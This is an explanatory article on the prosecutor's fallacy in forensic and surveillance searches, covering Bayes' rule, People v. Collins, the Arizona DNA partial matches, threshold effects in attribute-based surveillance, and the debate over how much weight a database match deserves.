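# The prosecutor's fallacy in database and pattern searches: why a match found by searching may point to an innocent person

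## What is the prosecutor's fallacy?

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the small chance that an innocent person would match a piece of evidence as the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. The evidence can be a DNA profile, a fingerprint, a face caught on camera or an eyewitness's description. The name comes from criminal trials, where the error usually favours the prosecution, although defence lawyers have used it too.

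Large collections of records make the error easy to commit. When investigators have a trace but no suspect, they can compare it with thousands or millions of stored records. Nearly all of the people in those records are innocent, and a few may match by chance. Judging how likely a match is to be the right person takes fairly simple probability, but lawyers and expert witnesses have repeatedly got it wrong.

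### Two probabilities that sound alike

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a guide for American judges and lawyers, explain it with two tosses of a fair coin. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of two heads is 1/4. Someone who knows that at least one toss came up heads can rule out two tails, which leaves three outcomes and makes the probability of two heads 1/3. This is written P(two heads | at least one head) = 1/3, where the bar means "given". Swapping the two events changes the probability, since P(at least one head | two heads) = 1.

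The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the probability of a match given innocence, P(match | innocent), for the probability of innocence given a match, P(innocent | match). The swap is hard to notice in ordinary English. Statements in the English DNA case of Deen, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1993, confused a one in three million chance of observing the DNA evidence if Deen was innocent with a one in three million chance that Deen was innocent, given the DNA evidence. Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* prints the two claims side by side, and a reader still has to go slowly to see the difference.

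Suppose one of a city's million residents has committed a crime. The offender left a trace showing a trait that 1 person in 10,000 has, and the police know nothing else about them.

| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent residents | about 100 | about 999,899 |

The police pick a resident at random, test him, and find that he has the trait. An innocent person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. But about 101 residents match and one of them is the offender, so the chance that this man did it is about 1 in 101, or 1 percent. A prosecutor who told the jury that the chance of his innocence was 1 in 10,000 would be badly wrong, because it is about 99 percent.

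The base rate is the share of true targets among the people searched, which in this example is one in a million. The false positive rate is the probability that a search or test flags a given person who is not a target, here 1 in 10,000. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true targets, here 1 in 101. Someone who commits the fallacy infers the positive predictive value from the false positive rate without considering the base rate.

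With DNA, experts usually report a random match probability, the probability that a randomly chosen unrelated person would have the same profile as the trace. The US Supreme Court defined the fallacy in those terms in *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), which UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* quotes: it is the assumption that the random match probability equals the probability that the defendant was not the source. (Being the source of a trace is also not quite the same as being guilty. A man may have bled in a shop that somebody else robbed. The example of the city leaves this out by supposing that only the offender could have left the trace.)

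### Bayes' rule in odds form

Counting works well when everybody in the city is equally suspect. Usually the police know something else, and Bayes' rule is the general way to combine a match with whatever they know. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that odds of 7 to 3 are a probability of 7 in 10. The rule is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

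The prior odds are the odds that the suspect is the source before the match is taken into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(source | match) equals P(match | source) × P(source) ÷ P(match), and the same holds with "not the source" in place of "source". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(match) and gives the rule.

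In the city of a million, the offender is certain to match and an innocent resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is 10,000. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 1 to 100, which is the probability of 1 in 101 shown in the table. If the test matched the real offender only half of the time, the likelihood ratio would drop to 5,000. This is why Kaye and Stern warn that a false positive rate alone is an incomplete measure of a match's strength as evidence.

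Now suppose that the crime took place in a locked building and that only ten people, all equally suspect, had keys. One of them has the trait. The prior odds are 1 to 9. The trait is as rare as before, so the likelihood ratio is still 10,000, and the posterior odds are about 1,100 to 1, a probability of 99.9 percent. The same match gave a probability of only 1 percent in the first case because the prior odds were much lower.

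Many experts now report likelihood ratios, and the odds form shows a second way to commit the fallacy with them. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes it as mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. The two are equal only if the prior odds are 1 to 1. Her example is a real murder case with the details altered. The victim's jacket had lost a zip pull tab, and a year later police found a tab of the same kind in the defendant's back yard. A witness had ordered 5 million such zips for the state. Cuellar guesses that the state also held 500 million tabs of other kinds, which makes the likelihood ratio 101. But only one of those 505 million tabs came from the victim's jacket, which gives prior odds of 1 to 505 million and posterior odds of about 1 to 5 million.

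The guess of 500 million does not affect the posterior odds, though Cuellar thinks it might, because adding tabs of other kinds raises the likelihood ratio and lowers the prior odds in the same proportion. The posterior odds do depend on the assumption that every tab in the state was equally likely to turn up in that yard. The police presumably had some reason to search there, and a good reason would raise the prior odds enormously.

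### Where the name comes from, and the opposite mistake

Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. An experienced deputy district attorney had insisted to one of them that the probability of guilt was one minus the frequency of the matching trait. If the defendant and perpetrator shared a blood type found in 10 percent of people, the prosecutor reasoned, the defendant was 90 percent likely to be guilty. To show the error, Thompson and Schumann supposed that every lawyer owns a briefcase, as does one person in ten in the general population. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90 percent likely to be a lawyer, which is absurd because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers.

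The size of the prosecutor's error depends on the other evidence. If that evidence makes guilt 20 percent likely, the blood match should raise the probability to 71 percent, well short of the prosecutor's 90 percent. If it makes guilt 50 percent likely, the correct figure is 91 percent, so the prosecutor's answer is nearly right. If it makes guilt 80 percent likely, the correct figure is 98 percent, and the fallacy helps the defence by understating the probability of guilt.

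Thompson and Schumann called a second error the defence attorney's fallacy because they first heard it from a criminal defence attorney. The error is to dismiss a match as irrelevant because many other people share the trait. In the city of a million, a lawyer making this error would point to the hundred innocent residents who match and conclude that the match shows nothing. The count is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the match raises the man's chance of being the offender from one in a million to one in 101, which is nearly 10,000 times as high. The argument is even weaker in the case of the ten keyholders, because almost none of the other people in the city who share the trait could have entered the building.

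Thompson and Schumann ran two experiments to see how often people reason in these ways. In the first, 144 undergraduates read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. Police caught a suspect nearby who fitted the clerk's description, and found the mask and the money in a bin. At that point the students put the probability of guilt at .25 on average. They then learned that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair inside the mask. Half of them read that there was only a 2 percent chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2 percent of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

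Both groups had the same information. In the first group, 16 of 72 students answered exactly .98, the figure the prosecutor's fallacy produces, compared with 3 of 72 in the second. Six students in the first group and 12 in the second kept their original estimate, which Thompson and Schumann counted as the defence attorney's fallacy. This difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The students' final estimates averaged .63, but would have averaged .93 if they had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting estimates.

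In the second experiment, 73 students read about a murder in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. A detective notices that a neighbour is wearing a bandage and puts the probability of his guilt at .10. He then learns that the neighbour has the killer's blood type, which 1 person in 100 has. The students read a prosecution argument and a defence argument, each based on a fallacy. Twenty-one called the prosecution's argument correct, 50 called the defence's correct, and only 16 recognised that both were wrong. When asked what the detective's estimate should now be, 48 gave the match no weight in at least one of their two answers, and three gave an answer consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy. The average answer was .28, whereas Bayes' rule gives .92.

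On these numbers, people are more inclined to undervalue a match than to overvalue it, at least after someone has argued for undervaluing it. Thompson and Schumann acknowledged that students giving percentages in a half-hour session differ from a jury reaching a verdict, but they still thought the prosecutor's fallacy was the greater danger in court. A juror who overrates a match may convict because of it, whereas a juror who ignores it is no more likely to err than if the judge had excluded it.

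### *People v. Collins*

The best-known courtroom example predates the term "prosecutor's fallacy". In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in San Pedro, Los Angeles, and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with blondish hair running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple with a yellow Lincoln, fitted this description, though there was a dispute over whether Malcolm had shaved off his beard by then. Brooks could not identify either of them, and Bass had been unsure of Malcolm at a police line-up.

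To strengthen the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, under which the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself. The table comes from Sullivan's (1968) majority opinion for the California Supreme Court in *People v. Collins*.

| Characteristic | Prosecutor's figure |
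|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1/1000 |

Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor wanted the jury to infer that the chance the defendants were innocent was 1 in 12 million, and added that the real figure was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction with one judge dissenting.

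Sullivan found no evidence for any of the six figures, and no proof that the characteristics were independent. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Beards and moustaches are not independent, since most men with beards also have moustaches. When events are dependent, the correct rule is P(C and D) = P(C) × P(D | C), and multiplying their individual frequencies instead can make a combination look far rarer than it is.

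Fairley and Mosteller (1974), in *A Conversation About Collins*, suggest a more charitable reading of the prosecutor's calculation, which works up the table from the bottom. Perhaps 1 couple in 1,000 was interracial, perhaps 1 in 10 of *those* couples included a Black man with a beard, perhaps 1 in 3 of the remaining couples included a blonde woman, and so on. Each figure then already allows for the ones before it, so multiplying them is legitimate. But nobody had checked the figures themselves. They point out that the prosecution could have done a small survey, for instance by counting cars and couples near the alley at the same time of day.

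Sullivan's other objection concerns the fallacy itself. Even if the 1 in 12 million is right, it is the probability that a random couple would fit the description, and another couple in the area might also fit. In an appendix, Sullivan calculated a chance of about 41 percent that a second such couple exists, given that there is at least one. In Fairley and Mosteller's simplified version, the formula is 1 − m/(eᵐ − 1), where m is the number of couples who could have been there multiplied by the probability that any one of them fits.

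The 41 percent holds only if m is about 1, which means about 12 million eligible couples. Sullivan admitted that nobody could determine the number of eligible couples and said only that it exceeded several million. Fairley and Mosteller show how much the chance of a second matching couple can vary. With 250,000 eligible couples, it falls to about 1 percent. If 1 in 25,000 of those couples fits the description instead, a second match is almost certain, with odds of about 2,200 to 1.

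Even a correctly calculated probability that a second matching couple existed would not be the probability that the Collinses were innocent. Bayes' rule gives the probability of innocence more directly. If they were one couple among 12 million, with no other evidence against them, a likelihood ratio of 12 million would bring the odds of their guilt to about even. Among 250,000 couples, it would bring the odds to 48 to 1, or 98 percent. The court was right that the prosecutor had proved nothing, but a truly rare description combined with a small pool of candidates would have been strong evidence if the witnesses were reliable. As Sullivan noted, the driver might have worn a false beard, and multiplying frequencies does not account for that possibility.

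### What a search changes

The neighbour with the bandage was a suspect before anyone tested his blood. A database search compares one trace with many stored records to find a suspect when the police have none. The person it finds becomes a suspect because of the match, and there may be no other evidence against them, such as a bandage.

What a DNA match shows about a defendant depends on the other evidence. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, the English judges Phillips, Jowitt and Keene (1996) considered a DNA profile that only 26 men in the United Kingdom would share. If the defendant has a convincing alibi at the other end of England, he is probably innocent despite the match. If he was near the scene, the match becomes very significant, because it would be almost incredible for two of the 26 to have been there.

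The murder in Thompson and Schumann's second experiment took place in a city of 200,000 people, about 2,000 of whom would share the killer's blood type. Given the bandage and the detective's starting estimate of .10, the match makes the neighbour 92 percent likely to be guilty. If the detective had instead tested the whole city and arrested one of the residents who matched, knowing nothing else about him, the likelihood ratio would still be 100. But the prior odds would be 1 to 199,999, and the man would have about one chance in 2,000 of being the killer. The defence's argument in the experiment, that the suspect was merely one of 2,000 people, would give the right probability for this man, although it was wrong about the neighbour.

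Even when a trait is rare, the prosecutor's fallacy can greatly overstate the probability of guilt if the suspect was found by searching for that trait. Thompson and Schumann thought the fallacy would make little practical difference when fewer than 1 percent of people share the trait, because Bayes' rule then also gives a probability near certainty. This is true of the suspects they had in mind, who were already implicated by other evidence. If that evidence makes someone 20 percent likely to be guilty, a match on a trait shared by 1 in 10,000 people raises the probability to 99.96 percent. If the same trait is the only reason a resident was picked out of a million, the probability is 1 percent.

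Once a search has given the police a man's name, they can look for more evidence, and a bandage they notice on him then can be as strong evidence as one they noticed before the search. But the evidence has to be independent, meaning that the way the search selected him did not make him more likely to be wearing a bandage if he is innocent.

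## How many innocent people will a search match by chance?

In the city of a million, multiplying the 999,999 innocent residents by the false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 gives the figure of about 100 innocent matches. In general, a search of n innocent people with a false positive rate of q produces nq chance matches on average.

This number is an average and not a probability. Probably?'s *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a profile that one person in ten has and a database of ten people. Here nq is 1, but a match is not certain. Each innocent person has a 0.9 chance of not matching, so the chance that none of the ten matches is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. That leaves a 65 percent chance of at least one match. The general formula is:

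P(at least one chance match) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is small, the chance of at least one false match is very close to 1 − e^(−nq). If nq is 0.01, that chance is about 1 percent, and if nq is 5, it is over 99 percent. The formula assumes that different people's matches are independent. The expected number of false matches is nq even without that assumption, as long as q is the average rate for the people searched.

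### How many of the matches are right?

A search may also find the people it is meant to find. Suppose that there are r targets among the people searched, and that the search flags each of them with probability s, the detection rate. It will then flag rs targets and nq innocent people on average, so the positive predictive value is:

positive predictive value = rs / (rs + nq)

This is Bayes' rule again, using numbers of people instead of probabilities. Dividing rs by nq gives (s/q) × (r/n), the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

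The table shows a search of a million innocent people and 100 targets with a detection rate of 90 percent.

| False positive rate | Expected true matches | Expected chance matches | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 90 in a million | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Half of the people flagged are innocent, even though the false positive rate is only 90 in a million. Judging a match requires comparing nq, the expected number of innocent people flagged, with rs, the expected number of people correctly flagged.

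When the police are looking for the source of a single trace, r is at most 1. If they do not know whether the source is in the database, r is the probability that he is. Suppose that r is one half, that a search always recognises the true source, and that a million innocent people each have a one in a million chance of matching. Then rs is 0.5 and nq is 1, so over many such searches a third of the matches would be right.

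Real DNA searches differ in whether they are likely to match an innocent person by chance. Forensic laboratories describe a person's DNA by its variants at a set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, and a damaged or mixed sample may give results at only some of them. European countries compare their DNA databases through a system called Prüm. When Britain was considering whether to join, Tully and Pope (2014), in *Statistical Study*, estimated how many chance matches it should expect. They multiplied the number of records in one database by the number in the other, and then by the probability that two random profiles match.

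Comparing Britain's unmatched crime-scene profiles with the databases of 12 countries would produce an estimated 870 chance matches at six loci, 80 at seven and 4 at eight. Researchers tested the estimation method on countries that had already exchanged data. It predicted 259 chance matches between French crime-scene profiles and the German database, compared with an actual 211, and 57 between the French profiles and the Dutch database, compared with an actual 51.

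In French and Dutch experience, only 26 to 38 percent of six-locus matches were true. The share rose to 82 to 94 percent at seven loci and to about 98 percent or more at eight and above.

Britain could have avoided most of the false matches by refusing to share profiles with fewer than eight loci, but it would have lost real matches too. At the French and Dutch proportions, the 80 chance matches at seven loci would come with between 370 and 1,300 true ones. Tully and Pope instead recommended that laboratories retest the sample behind any six- or seven-locus match worth pursuing, to obtain more loci. The true source will match at the new loci too, but an unrelated person who matched by chance probably will not.

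### Four kinds of search

The number of chances a search has to match an innocent person by chance depends on which records it compares. The United States' national DNA index, for example, holds offender profiles separately from crime-scene profiles. It has over 26.5 million offender profiles and over 1.48 million crime-scene profiles, according to ISHI News' *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026*.

| Search | Chances for an accidental match |
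|---|---|
| One trace against many people | One per person: 26.5 million |
| One person against many unsolved crimes | One per trace: 1.48 million |
| Every record against every other | One per pair of people: about 351 trillion |
| Any m of k suspicious attributes | For each person, one per way of choosing m attributes from k |

Comparing one person with many unsolved crimes may not look like a search, since there is only one suspect. But suppose that the police arrest a man for theft and compare him with every stored trace, and that each trace is a partial profile which 1 person in 10 million shares. The expected number of chance matches is 0.148, so a man who left none of those traces has about a 14 percent chance of matching at least one. The police might then tell a jury that only 1 person in 10 million would match that trace. This would be true, but they would have given him 1.48 million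 opportunities to match something. (Complete profiles are far rarer than 1 in 10 million, so the danger lies mostly with partial ones and with weaker kinds of evidence.)

Comparing every record with every other creates many more opportunities for a chance match than comparing one record with the rest. A database of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each record can be paired with n − 1 others and each pair is counted once. The standard illustration is the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. The chance that somebody else in the group shares one particular member's birthday is only about 6 percent.

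### The Arizona matches

This difference was central to a dispute over DNA evidence in the United States. In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, and two colleagues reported that two apparently unrelated people in the state's offender database had the same DNA at 9 of the 13 loci then in use. Bicka Barlow, a public defender in San Francisco, later heard of the finding while representing a man whom a database search had linked to a victim at nine loci. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), the prosecutor in his case put the odds of a coincidental match at 1 in 108 trillion.

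Barlow subpoenaed a full comparison of the Arizona database. Among its 65,493 profiles, 122 pairs matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12. If matches were really so improbable, it seemed that a database this size should not contain any. Barlow argued in court that the state's statistics could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, calculated how many pairs of people in the database should match at nine of 13 loci if the statistics were right. Two unrelated people have the same DNA at a typical locus about 1 time in 13.66. The chance that they match at nine particular loci and differ at the other four is therefore (1/13.66)⁹ × (1 − 1/13.66)⁴, or about 1 in 22 billion. But 65,493 people make 2.14 billion pairs, and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13, so there are about 1.5 trillion chances for a nine-locus match. At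 1 in 22 billion each, the expected number of matching pairs is 68.

The mathematician Keith Devlin thought that the Arizona result dramatically contradicted the match probabilities, and predicted that the FBI's national database, then 3 million profiles, would contain several pairs alike at all 13 loci. Brenner pointed out that Devlin had confused the number of people with the number of pairs. By the calculations in *The Rarity of DNA Profiles* (Weir 2007), a database would need between 8 million and 28 million unrelated people for an even chance that any two matched at all 13 loci.

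The prosecutor's figure was a random match probability for one particular profile at one particular set of loci, whereas the Arizona count included any two people who matched at any nine loci. At Brenner's average rate, the chance of matching at nine given loci is about 1 in 17 billion, so a search of the Arizona database for one such profile would have roughly a 1 in 250,000 chance of finding an unrelated person who matched. The same match probability gives 68 matching pairs in that database when every pair of people is compared at every set of nine loci.

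An Australian comparison shows how much the number of possible ways to match matters. According to the University of Washington lecture slides *Matching and Partial Matching*, Weir had earlier compared every pair of the 14,768 profiles in an Australian database, about 109 million pairs, and found no nine-locus matches. That database recorded only nine loci, so two profiles could match at nine loci in only one way, rather than the 715 ways possible with 13 loci. Brenner's average rate would predict 0.007 matches.

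The Arizona pairs were also not full matches. Each pair differed at one or more of the remaining loci, so a complete crime-scene profile would have distinguished the two people, but a sample that yielded only the nine shared loci would not have.

Arizona had 122 pairs that matched at nine loci, where Brenner expected 68, and 20 that matched at ten, where he expected about two. The excess probably arose because some of the people were related. Weir puts the chance of a match at all 13 loci at about 5 in a million for full siblings, compared with 2 in 100 trillion for unrelated people. The pairs that matched at 11 and 12 loci were siblings, according to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2014).

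Mueller (2008), in *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies*, tested this explanation more strictly by simulating the database many times to see which assumptions could produce both the nine-locus and ten-locus counts. With no relatives, the simulations averaged 100 nine-locus pairs, fairly close to the real count, but only 3.9 ten-locus pairs, and the probability of a result as extreme as Arizona's was below 1 in 5 million. Adding parents and their children barely improved the fit. The simulations fitted only if the database held very roughly 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of full siblings and the population was slightly divided into groups with different DNA frequencies. Even the best versions gave results as extreme as Arizona's only about 9 to 12 percent of the time.

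A probability of 9 to 12 percent is no reason to reject a model. It seems plausible that 3 to 9 percent of convicted offenders would have a sibling in the same database, but that range was still a guess. Mueller suggested checking how many of a few hundred people in the database had a sibling in it, and complained that officials were refusing researchers access to the records. Kaye, in *Trawling DNA Databases for Partial Matches*, thought that claims of dramatic departures from the expected numbers were exaggerated, but he too wanted the anonymised records opened to research.

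The nine-locus figures from Arizona are rather close to what the match probabilities for unrelated people predict, so the Arizona count does not refute those probabilities. It does show that they do not hold for relatives. If the offender could be the defendant's brother, 1 in 108 trillion is the wrong figure to give the jury.

### Any 15 of 1,000 attributes

Two profiles could match at nine loci in 715 ways, which made nine-locus matches 715 times as common as they would have been if only one set of nine loci had counted. Comparisons can also multiply within a single examination if the examiner tries many ways of lining up two marks. When a system looks for any combination of many attributes, the multiplier can be enormous.

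*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) studies systems that watch a whole population for suspicious attributes, such as having visited a certain place or made a certain payment, and flag anyone who matches enough of them. In its main example, there are 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

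If the system required a match on 15 attributes chosen in advance, an innocent person's chance of matching all of them would be 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. The system would almost certainly never flag an innocent person, even if it screened everyone who has ever lived.

But the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. For each choice, the chance that an innocent person matches those 15 and none of the other 985 is 0.005¹⁵ × 0.995⁹⁸⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.00015 that an innocent person matches exactly 15. Including people who match 16 or more raises the total. Pollanen uses the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, and gets 0.000226 for 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, that chance would produce about 226 false alerts.

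The number is less surprising in light of what an ordinary person's record looks like. With 1,000 attributes at 0.5 percent each, the average innocent person matches five. Fifteen is only three times the average, and among a million people there will be a couple of hundred with three times the average. Pollanen contrasts this with a search for a complete DNA profile, where the match probability is about 1 in a trillion and a million records give an nq of about one in a million. (Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a search weakens even a match of that kind.)

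The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, but real ones occur together, like the beards and moustaches in *Collins*. Someone who takes a bus through one flagged street will probably pass through the next one too. Correlation leaves the average number of matches at five but makes very high counts more common, because one coincidence can produce many matches.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 1,000 attributes form 100 bundles of ten, and that a person who matches one attribute in a bundle matches all ten. An innocent person still matches five attributes on average, but matching any two bundles is now enough to reach 15. About 9 percent of innocent people would match two or more bundles, so the city would have about 90,000 false alerts instead of 226.

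Pollanen's own estimate is also drastic. He calculates that tracking a city through 10,000 map cells is equivalent to about 64 independent observations if movements are correlated over about 500 metres. He describes this part of the paper as heuristic, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The effect was much milder in the one set of personal records he tried. He took 30,162 people from American census data, treated them all as innocent, and gave them 15 attributes such as self-employment and high income. Under the Poisson formula, 3.7 percent would be expected to match at least six attributes, but 5.9 percent did.

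**Growing data.** A system that keeps adding attributes without raising its threshold soon flags too many innocent people. If the 1,000 attributes become 2,000 and the threshold stays at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and false alerts rise from 226 to about 83,000 per million people. Pollanen describes a border security system that starts with 100 attributes, each matched by chance 1 percent of the time, and flags anyone who matches five. If the number of attributes grows by half each year, the average innocent traveller will match five after about four years. If the threshold were raised to ten, the average innocent traveller would still reach it after 5.7 years.

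Pollanen's four-year lifetime for the system is generous, because it would flag about 3,700 innocent travellers per million on its first day and more than half of them by the end. The failure is inevitable, as he claims, only if the threshold lags behind the data. If the main example grew to 2,000 attributes and the threshold rose in step, from 15 to 30, false alerts would fall to about one in every four million people by the same formula, provided that the new attributes were independent of the old ones. The problem is simpler in forensic databases, because they grow by adding people. A Belgian research project, summarised by the science policy office BELSPO, concluded that the thresholds for the country's DNA database must be reassessed periodically as it grows.

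Pollanen also compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people, one more heavily watched than the other. The system has 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches three. In the less watched neighbourhood, a resident matches each attribute by chance 0.5 percent of the time. In the other, more of the residents' activity is on record, so the rate is 2 percent. The first neighbourhood gets about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300. Residents of the second are four times as likely to match any given attribute, which results in 23 times as many false alerts.

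Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false alerts but makes their distribution even more unequal. If the system flags people at five matches, the same formula gives about 17 false alerts in the first neighbourhood and 5,300 in the watched one, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. Separate thresholds could bring the numbers close together. Flagging at six matches in the watched neighbourhood would give about 1,700 false alerts, and flagging at three in the other would give about 1,400. Pollanen acknowledges this but objects that separate thresholds merely write the unequal surveillance into the rules. The higher threshold would also make the system more likely to miss a real target in the watched neighbourhood, unless targets there match more attributes as well.

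### Raising the threshold

In Pollanen's main example, raising the threshold for flagging someone from 15 matches to 20 would cut the expected number of false alerts in a city of a million from 226 to about 0.3. This does not support the claim in his abstract that, beyond a critical scale, adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure. The higher threshold would also miss more targets, and how many depends on how much the targets stand out. Pollanen gives only a simple sketch of this because the answer differs from one application to another.

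Suppose the city contains ten targets and the number of attributes each one matches also follows a Poisson distribution. The table compares targets who match 20 attributes on average with targets who match ten on average.

| | Flag at 15 | Flag at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alerts | 226 | 0.3 |
| Targets found, if they average 20 matches | 9 | 5.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 4% | 94% |
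| Targets found, if they average 10 matches | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.4% | 9% |

If the targets average 20 matches, the higher threshold turns a nearly useless list into a very good one but misses almost half the targets. If they average ten, neither threshold works, because the lower one flags hundreds of innocent people to find at most a target or two, and the higher one finds almost nobody.

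Correlation could undo the benefit of a higher threshold even in the favourable case. When attributes come in bundles of ten, anyone who matches two bundles has 20 matches, so moving the threshold from 15 to 20 would remove none of the 90,000 false alerts. Measuring how strongly the attributes in a working system are correlated, and how far its targets stand out from everyone else, requires operational data. Pollanen had none, because the organisations that run such systems generally keep their data proprietary or classified.

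## Is a DNA match weaker evidence when it comes from a database search?

A search that compares a trace with hundreds of thousands of people may match an innocent person by chance. For this reason, two committees of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took the view in the 1990s that a match found by searching deserves less weight than the same match with someone the police already suspected. Other statisticians replied that a match is slightly *stronger* evidence after a search, provided that only one person in the database matches.

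The disagreement makes little practical difference when the random match probability is 1 in a septillion, because the number stays tiny after any proposed adjustment. It matters a great deal when an old or damaged trace yields only a few loci.

### The case for discounting

The council's 1992 committee proposed dividing the loci into two sets, as Kaye (2025) describes in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the manual that American judges consult on science. A laboratory would search the database using a few loci, test other loci in the person it found, and give the jury the match probability for those other loci only.

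The reasoning behind this is sound but incomplete. The suspect was bound to match at the loci used to find him, but the search did not use the new loci, so a match there is independent evidence.

When the sample is good, the rule weakens the prosecution's case very little. At the average rate that Brenner used for the Arizona database, an unrelated person would match at seven new loci about 1 time in 89 million. When the sample is badly degraded, there may be no new loci to test, and the jury would then hear no DNA statistic.

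The 1996 committee instead proposed multiplying the random match probability, p, by the number of people in the database, n. If p is 1 in a million and the database holds 100,000 people, the jury would hear a figure of 1 in 10. Kaye compares this to a lottery. One ticket has a negligible chance of winning, but someone who holds n tickets has n times that chance.

Multiplying makes most sense for judging searches as a practice. If the police run many searches for people who are not in the database, np is roughly the share of searches that will incriminate an innocent person. Scientists make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses and report the one that worked. In 2000 the FBI's DNA Advisory Board took much the same position as the committee.

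In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr gave a stronger argument for the rule. He objected to testing whether this particular man had left the trace, because that hypothesis came from the search result itself. Before the search, the police could have stated the hypothesis that the source was somewhere in the database. If everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source, a single match has a likelihood ratio of 1/(np) for that hypothesis. With a match probability p of 1 in a million and a database of n = 100,000 people, the ratio is only 10.

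### Balding and Donnelly's derivation

Stockmarr was arguing against a position that Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, had set out three years earlier. They started from the observation that a search with a single match produces two pieces of evidence. The suspect matches the trace (call this M), and none of the other people in the database do (call this O). If G means that the suspect is the source, the likelihood ratio is:

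LR = P(M and O | G) / P(M and O | not G)

By the multiplication rule for dependent events, this splits into two factors:

LR = [P(O | G) / P(O | not G)] × [P(M | G and O) / P(M | not G and O)]

The factor containing M is the ordinary likelihood ratio for a DNA match, which is 1/p.

The factor containing O is greater than 1 because the search is slightly more likely to find no other match if the suspect is the source than if he is not. If he is the source, anybody else in the database could match only by coincidence. If he is not, somebody else could also match because that person left the trace.

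To find out how much less likely, let A mean that the source is not among the other people in the database. Balding and Donnelly assume that a search never overlooks the true source, so O cannot happen unless A is true. This gives:

P(O | not G) = P(O | A and not G) × P(A | not G)

They also assume that the other people in the database are just as likely to escape a coincidental match whether the trace came from the suspect or from someone outside the database. Then P(O | A and not G) equals P(O | G), and the two cancel when one divides. The factor containing O is simply 1/P(A | not G), and the whole likelihood ratio is:

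LR = 1 / [p × P(A | not G)]

Suppose that a million people are equally suspect and 100,000 of them are in the database. If the suspect is not the source, there is a 90 percent chance that the source is outside the database. Dividing by 0.9 raises the likelihood ratio by 11 percent. Balding and Donnelly thought an increase of this size could usually be ignored, which would slightly favour the defendant. (There is another small effect in the same direction. Finding only one person with the profile among 100,000 suggests that the profile is at least as rare as the laboratory thought.)

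Their best-known example is a database of everyone on earth. If a search of it finds exactly one match, and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person must be the source. The formula gives the same result, because P(A | not G) is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. But a search of everyone on earth is certain to find a match, so if the strength of the evidence depended on how surprising it was to find one, this match would be worthless.

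Defenders of multiplying p by n can answer that np was meant only for databases much smaller than the population, and Kaye states it with that restriction. A second example is harder for them to answer. The police test a suspect, find that he matches, and then search the database for anyone else who matches and find no one. The search shows only that the other people in the database did not leave the trace. But if searching n people weakens a match by a factor of n, the search has badly damaged the case against him, and a defence lawyer should always demand such a search.

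Balding and Donnelly also compared two trials with the same evidence. In one, a shaky eyewitness identifies a man and his DNA then matches. In the other, the police first find the man through a database search, and the same shaky eyewitness then identifies him. If the identification is independent of the DNA match, the jurors in both trials know the same things and have no reason to reach different verdicts.

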